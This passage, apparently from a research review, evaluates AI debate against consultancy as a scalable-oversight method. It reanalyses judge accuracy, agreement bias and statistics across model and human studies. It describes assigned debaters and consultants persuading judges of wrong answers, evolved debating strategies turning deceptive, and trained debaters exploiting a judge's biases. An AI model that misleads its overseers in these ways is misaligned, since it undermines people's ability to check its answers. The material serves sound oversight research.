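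Agreement bias alone could produce the fall in consultancy accuracy. Suppose a judge hears equal numbers of right and wrong consultants and agrees with 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 65%. If every consultant becomes more persuasive by the same amount in log-odds, enough to raise agreement with right consultants to 95%, agreement with wrong ones rises to 76% and accuracy drops to 59.5%. Wrong consultants gain more percentage points only because right ones were already close to 100%.

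Khan and colleagues also added a point for a consultant that always convinces the judge, which by definition leaves accuracy at 50%, and this pulled their trend line down. They suggest that optimisation may help consultants discover deceptive arguments. That may be true, but to show it they would need to find that the judge's sensitivity fell, not just its threshold.

A judge's general taste for polished writing can't explain why accuracy rises in debate, because if both debaters become more persuasive by the same amount, the changes cancel. For accuracy to rise, persuasiveness has to help the correct side more. The tournament ratings suggest that it did, since debaters did better when defending the correct answer and this advantage grew with their overall rating.

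The reason some debaters were more persuasive is less clear. The underlying model mattered most, and a better model may understand the story better. Stronger debaters also used more and longer genuine quotations. Weaker ones invented quotations or omitted the tags that the checker needed, so the judge had less verified evidence. Part of the trend may therefore reflect better reading and correct formatting rather than skill at persuasion.

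The judge's own preferences also played some part. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to select the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately and the link between debater skill and accuracy weakened. But the trend isn't just the result of using the same model to select and judge arguments, because accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged arguments selected by GPT-4-Turbo.

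Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect with five debaters in one-round debates. On hidden-text tasks, higher-rated debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts, but the correct side's advantage grew only slightly. Selecting the best of four speeches raised a debater's rating without significantly raising accuracy, so debaters can evidently win more often without informing the judge better.

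Not every judge does worse with a stronger consultant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a GPT-4o judge did better with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one. The claims concerned Covid and climate, and the judge already had a good deal of information about both, so it may have been better able to recognise a good argument than a judge with no access to the story.

### Hidden-text tests from 2025 and later

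Newer work supports parts of this picture without repeating the main comparison. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used a debate setup based on the one from Kenton and colleagues and rated judges and debaters separately. On QuALITY, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters made judging neither easier nor harder. On BoolQ, capability made little difference in either role. The debater results are reassuring for anyone worried that strong debaters will fool the judge, but they don't reproduce the claim that strong debaters make the judge more accurate.

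In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) reported a strong correlation between a debating strategy's rating and judge accuracy (0.892 in one run). They evolved debating instructions over 20 generations, keeping those that won most often, and tested models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters on QuALITY.

That run used the smallest model and only 10 questions. It also included a family of strategies bred to lose, which widen the range of ratings and can make a correlation look much stronger than it would be among competent debaters. In another run, with 100 questions, deceptive strategies overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues compared training for persuasion with training for truth, so their results don't show whether debate still beats consultancy.

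Fleming's rerun of the original code is closer to a replication, but it used only 40 questions. After the correction to its consultancy average, debate led by 17.5 points, with a standard error of about 7. The interval runs from roughly 3 to 32 points, which is consistent with both the original result and a much smaller one.

No published study appears to have compared debate with double consultancy on a hidden-text task using a 2026 frontier model as the judge. Such a test would also need a new naive baseline, since a newer model may have seen the stories and questions in training.

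## Model judges who see the same question as the debaters

When the judge sees the same question as the debaters, the debaters have no hidden text to quote and can only offer reasoning. The judge may also already know the answer. Naive judging, which scored about 50% on QuALITY, is therefore a much harder baseline to beat here.

### Mathematics, logic, science and images

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on five sets of text questions and one set with images, using 128 questions from each.

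- MMLU has exam questions on a wide range of high-school and college subjects.
- TruthfulQA has questions written to tempt models into repeating popular falsehoods.
- GPQA has very hard science questions, this time without the expert's explanation.
- GSM8KQA has grade-school mathematics problems. The two options are short programs, and only one computes the right result.
- PrOntoQA has logic puzzles built from made-up facts. The wrong option is the correct chain of reasoning with its statements negated.
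- MMMU has college-level questions about images.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges were the same four models as in the hidden-text experiments. On the text questions, the judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy. GPT-3.5 was also more accurate with debate than with naive judging, where it answered on its own (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference between the two (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read the images, and its accuracy with debate did not differ significantly from naive judging (p = 0.11).

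One significant gain among four judges is weak evidence. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, would raise its p-value from 0.037 to about 0.15. But the experiment could also easily have missed a gain as small as 3 points, though it would probably have detected one of 7. With 640 text questions and accuracy near 75%, the difference between two protocols has a standard error of about 2.4 points, or a little less because the protocols share questions.

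Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from any protocol. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so its result is little evidence about weak models supervising strong ones. They interpret the results for the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, as showing a small benefit or none.

Khan and colleagues had earlier obtained similar results in a few experiments without a hidden text, where debate was no better than letting the judge answer directly. Kenton and colleagues point out that the judge in those experiments was the same model as the debaters, so the experiments didn't test whether debate helps a weaker judge.

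Debate can beat consultancy without beating naive judging. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were most accurate with naive judging, where they had no help, less accurate with debate, and least accurate with consultancy, where they heard a single assigned adviser. If a judge scores 80% alone, 78% after a debate and 70% after a consultancy, debate leads consultancy by 8 points but trails naive judging by 2.

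The study balanced answer order, used copies of one model as debaters and assigned consultants right and wrong answers equally often. It didn't match total length or include double consultancy, but cutting debates from three rounds to one, which in effect turns them into double consultancy, made no significant difference. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy therefore survives these controls on these tasks, but it probably comes from the judge hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal.

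The judges' mistakes may explain why arguments helped so little. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. In 6 of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the debater defending the wrong answer exploited an ambiguity in the question.

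The researchers suspect that chat models get much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and suggest fine-tuning judges for the task. Simpler fixes did not work. Giving the judge worked examples brought no significant improvement, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference.

### When the model chooses its own answer

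Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate on these tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own choice was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of image questions.

The results for open debate come from existing transcripts, sorted by the answer the model gave when asked directly. Because the transcripts are the same and the judge doesn't know which answer the model preferred, overall accuracy is essentially the same as in ordinary debate.

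In open consultancy, judges agreed with the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones, as on the hidden-text tasks. These effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge on the text and image questions. Weaker judges were less accurate with open debate than with open consultancy.

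The open-consultancy formula shows when each protocol gives higher accuracy. As before, *q* is the share of questions the model gets right, and *r* and *w* are the rates at which the judge accepts its right and wrong answers. Suppose debate lowers *r* by an amount *L* and lowers *w* by an amount *G*. Debate is then more accurate when (1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*, which means

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

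Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones in open consultancy, but 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones in open debate. These rates are invented, but the pattern is similar to the one in the experiment. *L* is then 10 points and *G* is 40 points, so the judge is equally accurate under both protocols if the model is right 80% of the time.

| Model is right | Open consultancy | Open debate | Always agreeing |
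|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 85.4% | 81.4% | 88% |
| 84% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 84% |
| 71% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 71% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 50% |

With the same judge and equally good debates, debate would look worse than open consultancy at 88% and better at 71%. To beat open consultancy at 88%, debate has to catch more than 7 extra percentage points of wrong answers for each point of right answers it loses. That figure falls to about 5 at 84% and about 2.4 at 71%.

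In practice, the rates would change with *q*. Judges caught wrong answers less often when the model had chosen them than when they were assigned to it, probably because the model tends to choose wrongly on harder questions. A model that deliberately chose wrong answers might also argue for them differently.

Against this baseline, debate's claim to catch more errors survives, but its claim to higher accuracy doesn't. For training, catching errors matters more.

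### A critic for code and logic puzzles

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates in which models chose their own positions. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's arguments, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's, on coding problems and visual logic puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally well in four and better in one. Showing the judge the proposed answers without any arguments generally worked as well or better.

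The worst result came from coding problems on which two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a solution. The judge endorsed 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the code. Elasky and colleagues later blamed ambiguous instructions and faulty tests in the dataset. A faulty test can fail correct code, which makes a judge that accepts the code appear wrong. But these flaws can't explain all of debate's 11 losses, because only eight of the 16 conditions involved code, so at least three losses were on the logic puzzles.

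In their May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues used 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of programming-competition problems with improved tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the model must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid of coloured cells. In their proposer-critic format, the critic may agree with the proposed solution, and both models then argue their positions. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

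The next table shows results for five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The macro-F1 gains are as published, and the balanced accuracies are approximations calculated from the published error rates.

| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain from debate | Judge's balanced accuracy, consultancy | Judge's balanced accuracy, debate | Critic's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
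| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points (p < 0.001) | 75% | 89% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points (p = 0.003) | 63% | 76% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (p < 0.001) | 67% | 81% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (p = 0.23) | 76% | 77% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) | 73% | 73% | 73% |

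With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the paper reports a range of 7 to 16 points for the three successful pairings.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The larger Qwen pairing's judge accepted about 95% of right answers under both protocols, but the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 61% to 33%. On the puzzles, an explanation from a lone adviser made the judge more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed grid, it rejected about 35% of right answers and accepted 41% of wrong ones. After the proposer explained its solution, Opus 4.5 rejected 4% of right answers and accepted 70% of wrong ones.

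#### What the critic has to contribute

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with a two-part condition. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic's advantage over the judge was close to zero or slightly negative. The debater model checked solutions better than it wrote them in all five pairings, so this ability alone isn't enough.

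Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts to see whether the judge had verified anything itself. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that the program would fail when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table of test cases, in which it claimed the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

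The condition fits the results, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Both parts of the condition held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. No person checked Claude's labels.

The critic's own scores also raise doubts about how much the judge contributed. In the three successful pairings, a judge that copied the critic's stance would have had a balanced accuracy within about 3 points of the real judge's. The format doesn't allow the speaking order to be swapped, so a strong preference for the last speaker, the critic, could have produced much the same verdicts as careful checking. Testing the judge with deliberately misleading critics would help distinguish the two.

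#### Rebuttals, length and a second consultant

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1 in the successful pairings. The judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of questions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment.

The debates without rebuttals also help to rule out length as an explanation. For the larger Qwen pairing, they used about 30,600 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while full consultancies used 38,000. The shorter debates still had a macro-F1 of 0.846, against 0.692 for consultancy. They also used fewer tokens than full consultancies in the other two successful pairings.

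Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether a second, independent consultant could replace the critic. Macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717 for the larger Qwen pairing, which was not a significant change (p = 0.24), and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 for the smaller one (p = 0.003). Extra computation therefore doesn't explain the larger pairing's gain from debate, though two opposing one-sided cases might still match debate.

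#### Classifier bias and a weak baseline

In reply to Julian Michael's objection to macro-F1, the group estimated how much the split of verdicts affected the result for the larger Qwen pairing. A judge that guessed at random, but agreed with the proposer as often as the real judge did, would have a macro-F1 of 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. The split therefore accounts for only about 1 point of the 14-point gain. The balanced accuracies in the table support this, since they rise by 13 to 14 points in all three successful pairings.

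Balanced accuracy still depends on the judge's threshold. By the earlier signal detection arithmetic, a neutral threshold would raise the larger Qwen pairing's balanced accuracy to about 76% in consultancy and 86% in debate. Agreement bias would account for roughly 4 points of the 14-point gap between the two protocols. The same calculation isn't reliable for the puzzles, because judges rejected at most three right answers under either protocol.

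Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't taking part in an adversarial debate. The group accepted this description and said it planned to train models on both kinds of debate. The result is therefore better evidence for giving judges an independent review than for making two models defend opposing answers.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the judge and its prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and verify the code itself. The judge sometimes invented a bug and rejected correct code that both debaters had endorsed. Elasky and colleagues tried a simpler prompt and a stronger judge on the same Qwen transcripts.

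| Judge and prompt | Consultancy macro-F1 | Debate macro-F1 | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points (p < 0.001) |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points (p < 0.001) |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points (p = 0.008) |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (p = 0.121) |

With a simpler prompt, debate scores hardly changed, while consultancy scores rose by up to 13 points. About half of debate's original gain over consultancy came from a prompt that happened to hurt consultancy. No single prompt was fair to every judge, though. With the gpt-oss judge, the simpler prompt lowered scores under every protocol, partly because it produced more badly formatted verdicts.

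Consultancy was also a weak baseline on the mathematics problems that the group added later. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer. Debate beat consultancy because the consultant lowered the judge's score.

For the larger Qwen pairing, debate keeps roughly half of its original advantage over open consultancy after the available checks on length and agreement bias. The advantage also looks large on the puzzles, but its size is less certain there because there are only 120 puzzles and they weren't rerun under the simpler prompt.

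### Factual claims the judge may already know

For their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote one true statement and one plausible false one about each of 100 narrow subjects in science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic passenger flights. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements for three rounds. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate, so its first answer served as a naive baseline for the same question.

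The table shows the eight model judges without special instructions about what to believe. The p-values include a Holm correction, which adjusts for running several tests.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
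| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 is the only judge with a significant gain, and the evidence for it is fragile. It corrected 13 wrong answers and abandoned 2 right ones, which gives an unadjusted p-value of about 0.007. Carro and colleagues adjusted this for the eight tests on proprietary models other than Claude. They also ran five tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and 18 on the open models, and adjusting for all 31 would give a p-value of roughly 0.2.

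The test also treats the two orders of each debate as separate questions. If GPT-5.2's verdict changed in both orders on most of the affected claims, it went from wrong to right on about seven claims and from right to wrong on one. The unadjusted p-value would then be 0.07. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy has the same problem and already misses the usual significance threshold after adjustment.

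Only Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Its final accuracy didn't differ significantly between consultancy and debate, so it didn't show debate's usual lead over assigned consultancy.

Among the open models, position bias accounts for most of Llama's decline in accuracy but not for Gemma's. After a debate, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. If Llama chose the first argument because of its position in a fixed share of debates and weighed the arguments in the rest, that share was about 41%, and its accuracy in the rest was about 72%, close to the 74.4% it scored before the debates. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. By the same calculation, its accuracy in the debates where it weighed the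 arguments was only about 46%.

The strong judges had little room to improve, because they probably knew many of the facts from training. Carro and colleagues studied judges that start out wrong by using system prompts to give models a true or false general belief about each topic. Averaged over both kinds of belief, debate raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (p < 0.001) and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o (p = 0.022).

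Debate did not significantly change average accuracy for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.2's average combined a rise from 86.4% to 99.5% for judges given true beliefs with a fall from 16.7% to 5.6% for those given false ones. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of these changes may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

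The study swapped argument order and limited the length of each turn, but it didn't match debate and consultancy on total length or include double consultancy. Debaters had to argue from a general belief that matched their side, so the one defending the false claim about supersonic policy had to claim that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. That should have made the false side easier for a knowledgeable judge to reject, yet most judges did no better after the debate than before it.

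## Human judges

In the first experiments with human judges, neither single-turn nor two-turn debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the results in 2022 in two papers on QuALITY questions, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and a sequel on two-turn debates. People wrote the arguments, and the judges could also read the story themselves for 90 seconds.

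Michael and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Each debater faced at most one rebuttal, so they had little reason to avoid claims that an opponent could later refute. The judges couldn't ask questions. They may also have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. Later results favour the last explanation. Accuracy stayed the same when Khan and colleagues let people question the debaters. But debate beat consultancy in experiments where the judges couldn't see the story. The later debates were also longer, though, so the number of rounds may have mattered too.

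### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of 90% after two extra rounds would score −0.25. The logarithm rewarded honest probabilities, and the deduction discouraged judges from prolonging a session until they had seen most of the story.

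| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, debate's 10-point lead over consultancy was barely significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% interval from about 0 to 21 points. A second analysis allowed for differences between judges and gave p = 0.0487. It didn't allow for repeated questions, but this probably matters little because each question came up only about 1.5 times per condition. It is more of a concern that the group collected debates from February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, when the judges already had plenty of practice with debates.

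Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But debaters wrote more per round, about 1,319 characters against 1,004. Multiplying by the average number of rounds gives roughly 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so debates had about 89% as much text. Consultancy judges also saw more quoted text. Debate's higher accuracy therefore can't be explained by its judges having more to read. However, the experiment didn't control for length, and judges who felt unsure could keep asking questions, which probably made the consultancies longer.

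Debate's whole lead over consultancy might come from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants argued for the right answer, judges must have agreed with about 88% of those to reach the 74% average. In the signal detection model used earlier, a judge with those rates would score 76% with a neutral threshold and 84%, the same as debate, after comparing two independent one-sided cases.

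The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An advocate for the other answer would have had a strong incentive to supply it.

Judges were no more accurate with GPT-4 debaters than with a GPT-4 consultant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a gain from debate. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy, debate minus consultancy, runs from about −15 to +10 percentage points. It is also unclear whether debate helps more with human debaters than with GPT-4, since the difference between the two effects has a p-value of about 0.14.

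GPT-4 was also unusually bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended a right one. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. Debate may therefore have shown no gain because GPT-4 argued badly in 2023.

### Debates between stronger models

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection, and this time people did better with debate. The researchers kept 21 of 30 paid annotators, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. They didn't select judges for accuracy because real supervisors wouldn't have an answer key.

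The main experiment had 47 questions and 953 judgements. Nobody judged the same question under two protocols. Some judges read a finished transcript, while others could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds. Overall, people were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% for naive judging.

Debate's lead over consultancy had a p-value of 0.001 with finished transcripts and 0.048 with live questioning. Khan and colleagues don't name a test beside these figures, so it isn't clear whether the p-values account for repeated judges and questions. Each person gave about 45 judgements, and about five people judged each question in each version. If those judgements were independent, a 10-point lead in one version would have a p-value of about 0.003. The published values are roughly what a test that ignores the repetition would give, though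 this doesn't prove that Khan and colleagues used such a test.

Having several judges read the same transcript could matter because one badly chosen quotation can mislead all of them. If verdicts on the same question under the same protocol had a correlation of 0.2, the standard errors would be about a third larger than in a simple test that treats verdicts as independent. The p-value would rise from 0.001 to roughly 0.015 for finished transcripts and from 0.048 to roughly 0.14 for live questioning, so only the result for finished transcripts would remain statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

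Debate also led in all six earlier trials that compared it with consultancy, which makes a fluke less likely. If the two protocols were equally good, debate would lead in all six only 1 time in 64. The trials used different models and prompts but drew their judges from the same pool, so they are stronger evidence that the lead holds across questions than that it holds across people.

The naive baseline came from a separate set of 24 questions, with 480 judgements. Debate's 28-point lead over it therefore includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. If the share of people who guessed correctly had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the naive score would have a standard error of about 5 points. An error of that size makes the size of the lead uncertain but is far too small to account for the lead. As with model judges, the lead also includes the benefit of seeing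 quotations from the story.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 14%, the judge accepted the consultant's wrong answer without plausible evidence for it. Judges seem to have been misled mostly by what the consultant left out, so hearing a case for the other answer would probably help them more than a warning to be suspicious.

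It is less clear whether people need the rebuttals. Model judges did as well after one round as after three, but Khan and colleagues didn't test people on one-round debates. None of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire during the trials said they usually decided after the first round. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 25% of the errors in human debates involved a judge who had stopped after one round. Both findings suggest that later rounds may matter more to people than to models, but neither measures their effect on accuracy.

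### Covid-19 claims and prior beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a topic people already had opinions about, using 121 true-or-false claims about Covid-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued the cases and cited sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. The study also included claims about climate change, but only model judges assessed those.

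Judges answered before and after each session. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. In the consultancies, judges corrected 79 answers and made 85 new errors, so the small decline isn't evidence that consultancy harmed their accuracy overall.

Judges agreed with 84% of consultants who argued for the right answer and 63% of those who argued for the wrong one, which gives an accuracy of 60.7% when the two groups are weighted equally. In the signal detection model, the same judges would score about 63% with a neutral threshold and 68% with two independent cases, only 2 points below debate. If strong prior beliefs gave judges' impressions of the two cases a correlation of −0.5, the two-case forecast would drop to 65%. Rebuttals could therefore have added a few points, but the sampling error is too large to be sure.

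Debate's final accuracy lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones. Consultants arguing for wrong answers account for much of the difference. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer 61% of the time when a consultant challenged it, compared with 39% for sceptical judges.

This doesn't establish that debate helps one group more than another. Rahman and colleagues used a regression to test whether debate's effect depended on prior belief, and the result wasn't significant (p = 0.13). The lead among sceptical judges wasn't significant either. The text reports p = 0.2 for that lead, which fits the counts much better than the p < 0.01 in one figure caption.

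### Science and technology claims

Carro and colleagues tested people on the same science and technology claims that they gave to model judges, and Claude Opus 4.5 again argued the cases. Each person judged only one claim, which avoids the problem of repeated judgments from the same person.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, correct answers rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), with p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests. Among the 80 people in consultancy, correct answers fell from 41 (51.25%) to 39 (48.75%), with a corrected p of 1.0. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

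The two p-values don't establish a difference between the protocols, because each comes from comparing one protocol with its own starting point. Consultancy's change of −2.5 points has a 95% interval of roughly −17 to +12, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. Debate's interval runs from about +7 to +26, so a true gain of 10 points would be compatible with both results.

If both protocols really raised accuracy by the same 10 points, then with these sample sizes and rates of changed answers, debate's gain would be significant about 53% of the time and consultancy's about 28%. In 38% of such experiments, debate's gain would be significant and consultancy's would not.

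A direct comparison is needed, but Carro and colleagues don't report one for human judges. The final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, which is not significant on these counts (p = 0.25, 95% interval about −6 to +24 points). The two changes differ by 18.8 points (p = 0.03).

### Final accuracy or change from the start

Before reading any arguments, the debate group scored 10 points below the consultancy group, which accounts for more than half of that 18.8-point difference. This starting gap could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Comparing changes in scores counts the closing of this gap as part of debate's gain, while comparing final scores does not adjust for it.

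When people are randomly assigned to protocols, comparing final scores and comparing gains estimate the same effect on average. Subtracting the starting score makes the estimate more precise only when people's first answers predict their final ones well, and in the consultancy group the correlation between them was only 0.15. A group that starts below 50% also tends to improve if some of its members guess again. In the debate group, 23 people changed their answers. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points.

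Debate seems to have helped people do better than guessing when deciding which answers to change. After a debate, they abandoned 19 of 54 wrong answers but only 4 of 38 right ones. After a consultancy, they changed their answers more often, but they abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (18 of 41 and 16 of 39).

For a fairer comparison, the last column of the table applies each protocol's rates of keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones to the same starting accuracy, that of the two groups combined. The p-values are calculated from the published counts, assuming that every session is independent.

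| Comparison | Debate's lead in final accuracy | Debate's lead in change | Lead from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 claims, 448 sessions each | 10.0 points (p = 0.002) | 8.3 points (p = 0.03) | 9.5 points (p = 0.002) |
| Science claims, 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges | 8.9 points (p = 0.25) | 18.8 points (p = 0.03) | 12.2 points (p = 0.08) |
| Science claims, 324 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges | 9.9 points (p = 0.11) | 12.7 points (p = 0.10) | 10.5 points (p = 0.08) |

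The third row adds people from two other conditions in the study by Carro and colleagues. They also read a debate and gave a verdict, but then discussed the claim with other people or with AI models. The row uses only their verdicts from before that discussion. With 324 debate judges, starting accuracy was 48.5%, close to the consultancy group's, and accuracy rose 10.2 points after debate instead of 16.3.

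The larger group's results are strong evidence that people improved on their own first answers. They corrected 58 wrong answers and abandoned 25 right ones (p < 0.001). Debate's lead over consultancy is still uncertain, mainly because only 80 people judged consultancies. Pay may also have affected the comparison, since people earned an average of £16.93 an hour in the main debate condition and £11.48 in consultancy.

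On the Covid-19 claims, debate leads by 8 to 10 points under all three methods. The true p-values are probably larger than those in the table, because many sessions involved the same people and claims. On the science claims, the estimated lead is similar or larger but much less certain.

### What changes when the judge is a person

Some controls matter less for human judges. They aren't copies of the debaters, so self-preference isn't a concern, and they are unlikely to have memorised the stories. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges assigned each answer a probability between 45% and 55% at the start of 91% of debates.

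Position bias is harder to dismiss. On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues found little of it in people who read a transcript, about as much as in GPT-4-Turbo, but more in naive judging. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, however, speaking order changed human accuracy by 22 points. A person who has already judged a debate can't give a fresh verdict on it, so experimenters have to swap the order across people. This keeps position bias from raising average accuracy, but it doesn't show which people would have changed their verdicts if the order had been reversed.

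Length matters as much for human judges as for models. In the Khan experiment, debate and consultancy had the same total word limit. In the studies of Covid-19 and science claims, each debate had two writers and each consultancy had one, and neither study compared the two at equal total length. The debate judges may therefore have benefited from extra information.

Agreement bias also matters, and judges' confidence helps to show why. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, although accuracy didn't improve. After debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68%. On the Covid-19 claims, judges' final probabilities had a Brier score of 0.335 after consultancy, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. After debate, the score was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

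None of these four comparisons between debate and consultancy included open or double consultancy for human judges. A smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues used conditions similar to both baselines. They gave 192 people difficult questions about law, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban. Everyone could chat freely with GPT-3.5, and half also read a short argument the model had written for each answer.

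People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time. The 4-point difference isn't statistically significant if the answers are treated as independent (p ≈ 0.22). The model alone scored 75%, so people in both groups would have done at least as well by accepting its answer. The experiment didn't include multi-round debate, so it didn't test whether rebuttals would help.

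Testing that would require a large study. If double consultancy scored about 85% and debate scored 4 percentage points higher or lower, an experiment would need roughly 1,200 independent judgements under each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main human experiment by Khan and colleagues had 953 judgements in total.

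## Debaters trained to win

The best-of-16 selection that Khan and colleagues used only chooses among arguments the debater would sometimes write anyway. Training makes the debater more likely to write arguments similar to those that persuaded the judge, so over thousands of debates it can develop habits it didn't have at the start. A debater rewarded for winning will tend to find any bias the judge still has, which makes training a harder test than selection.

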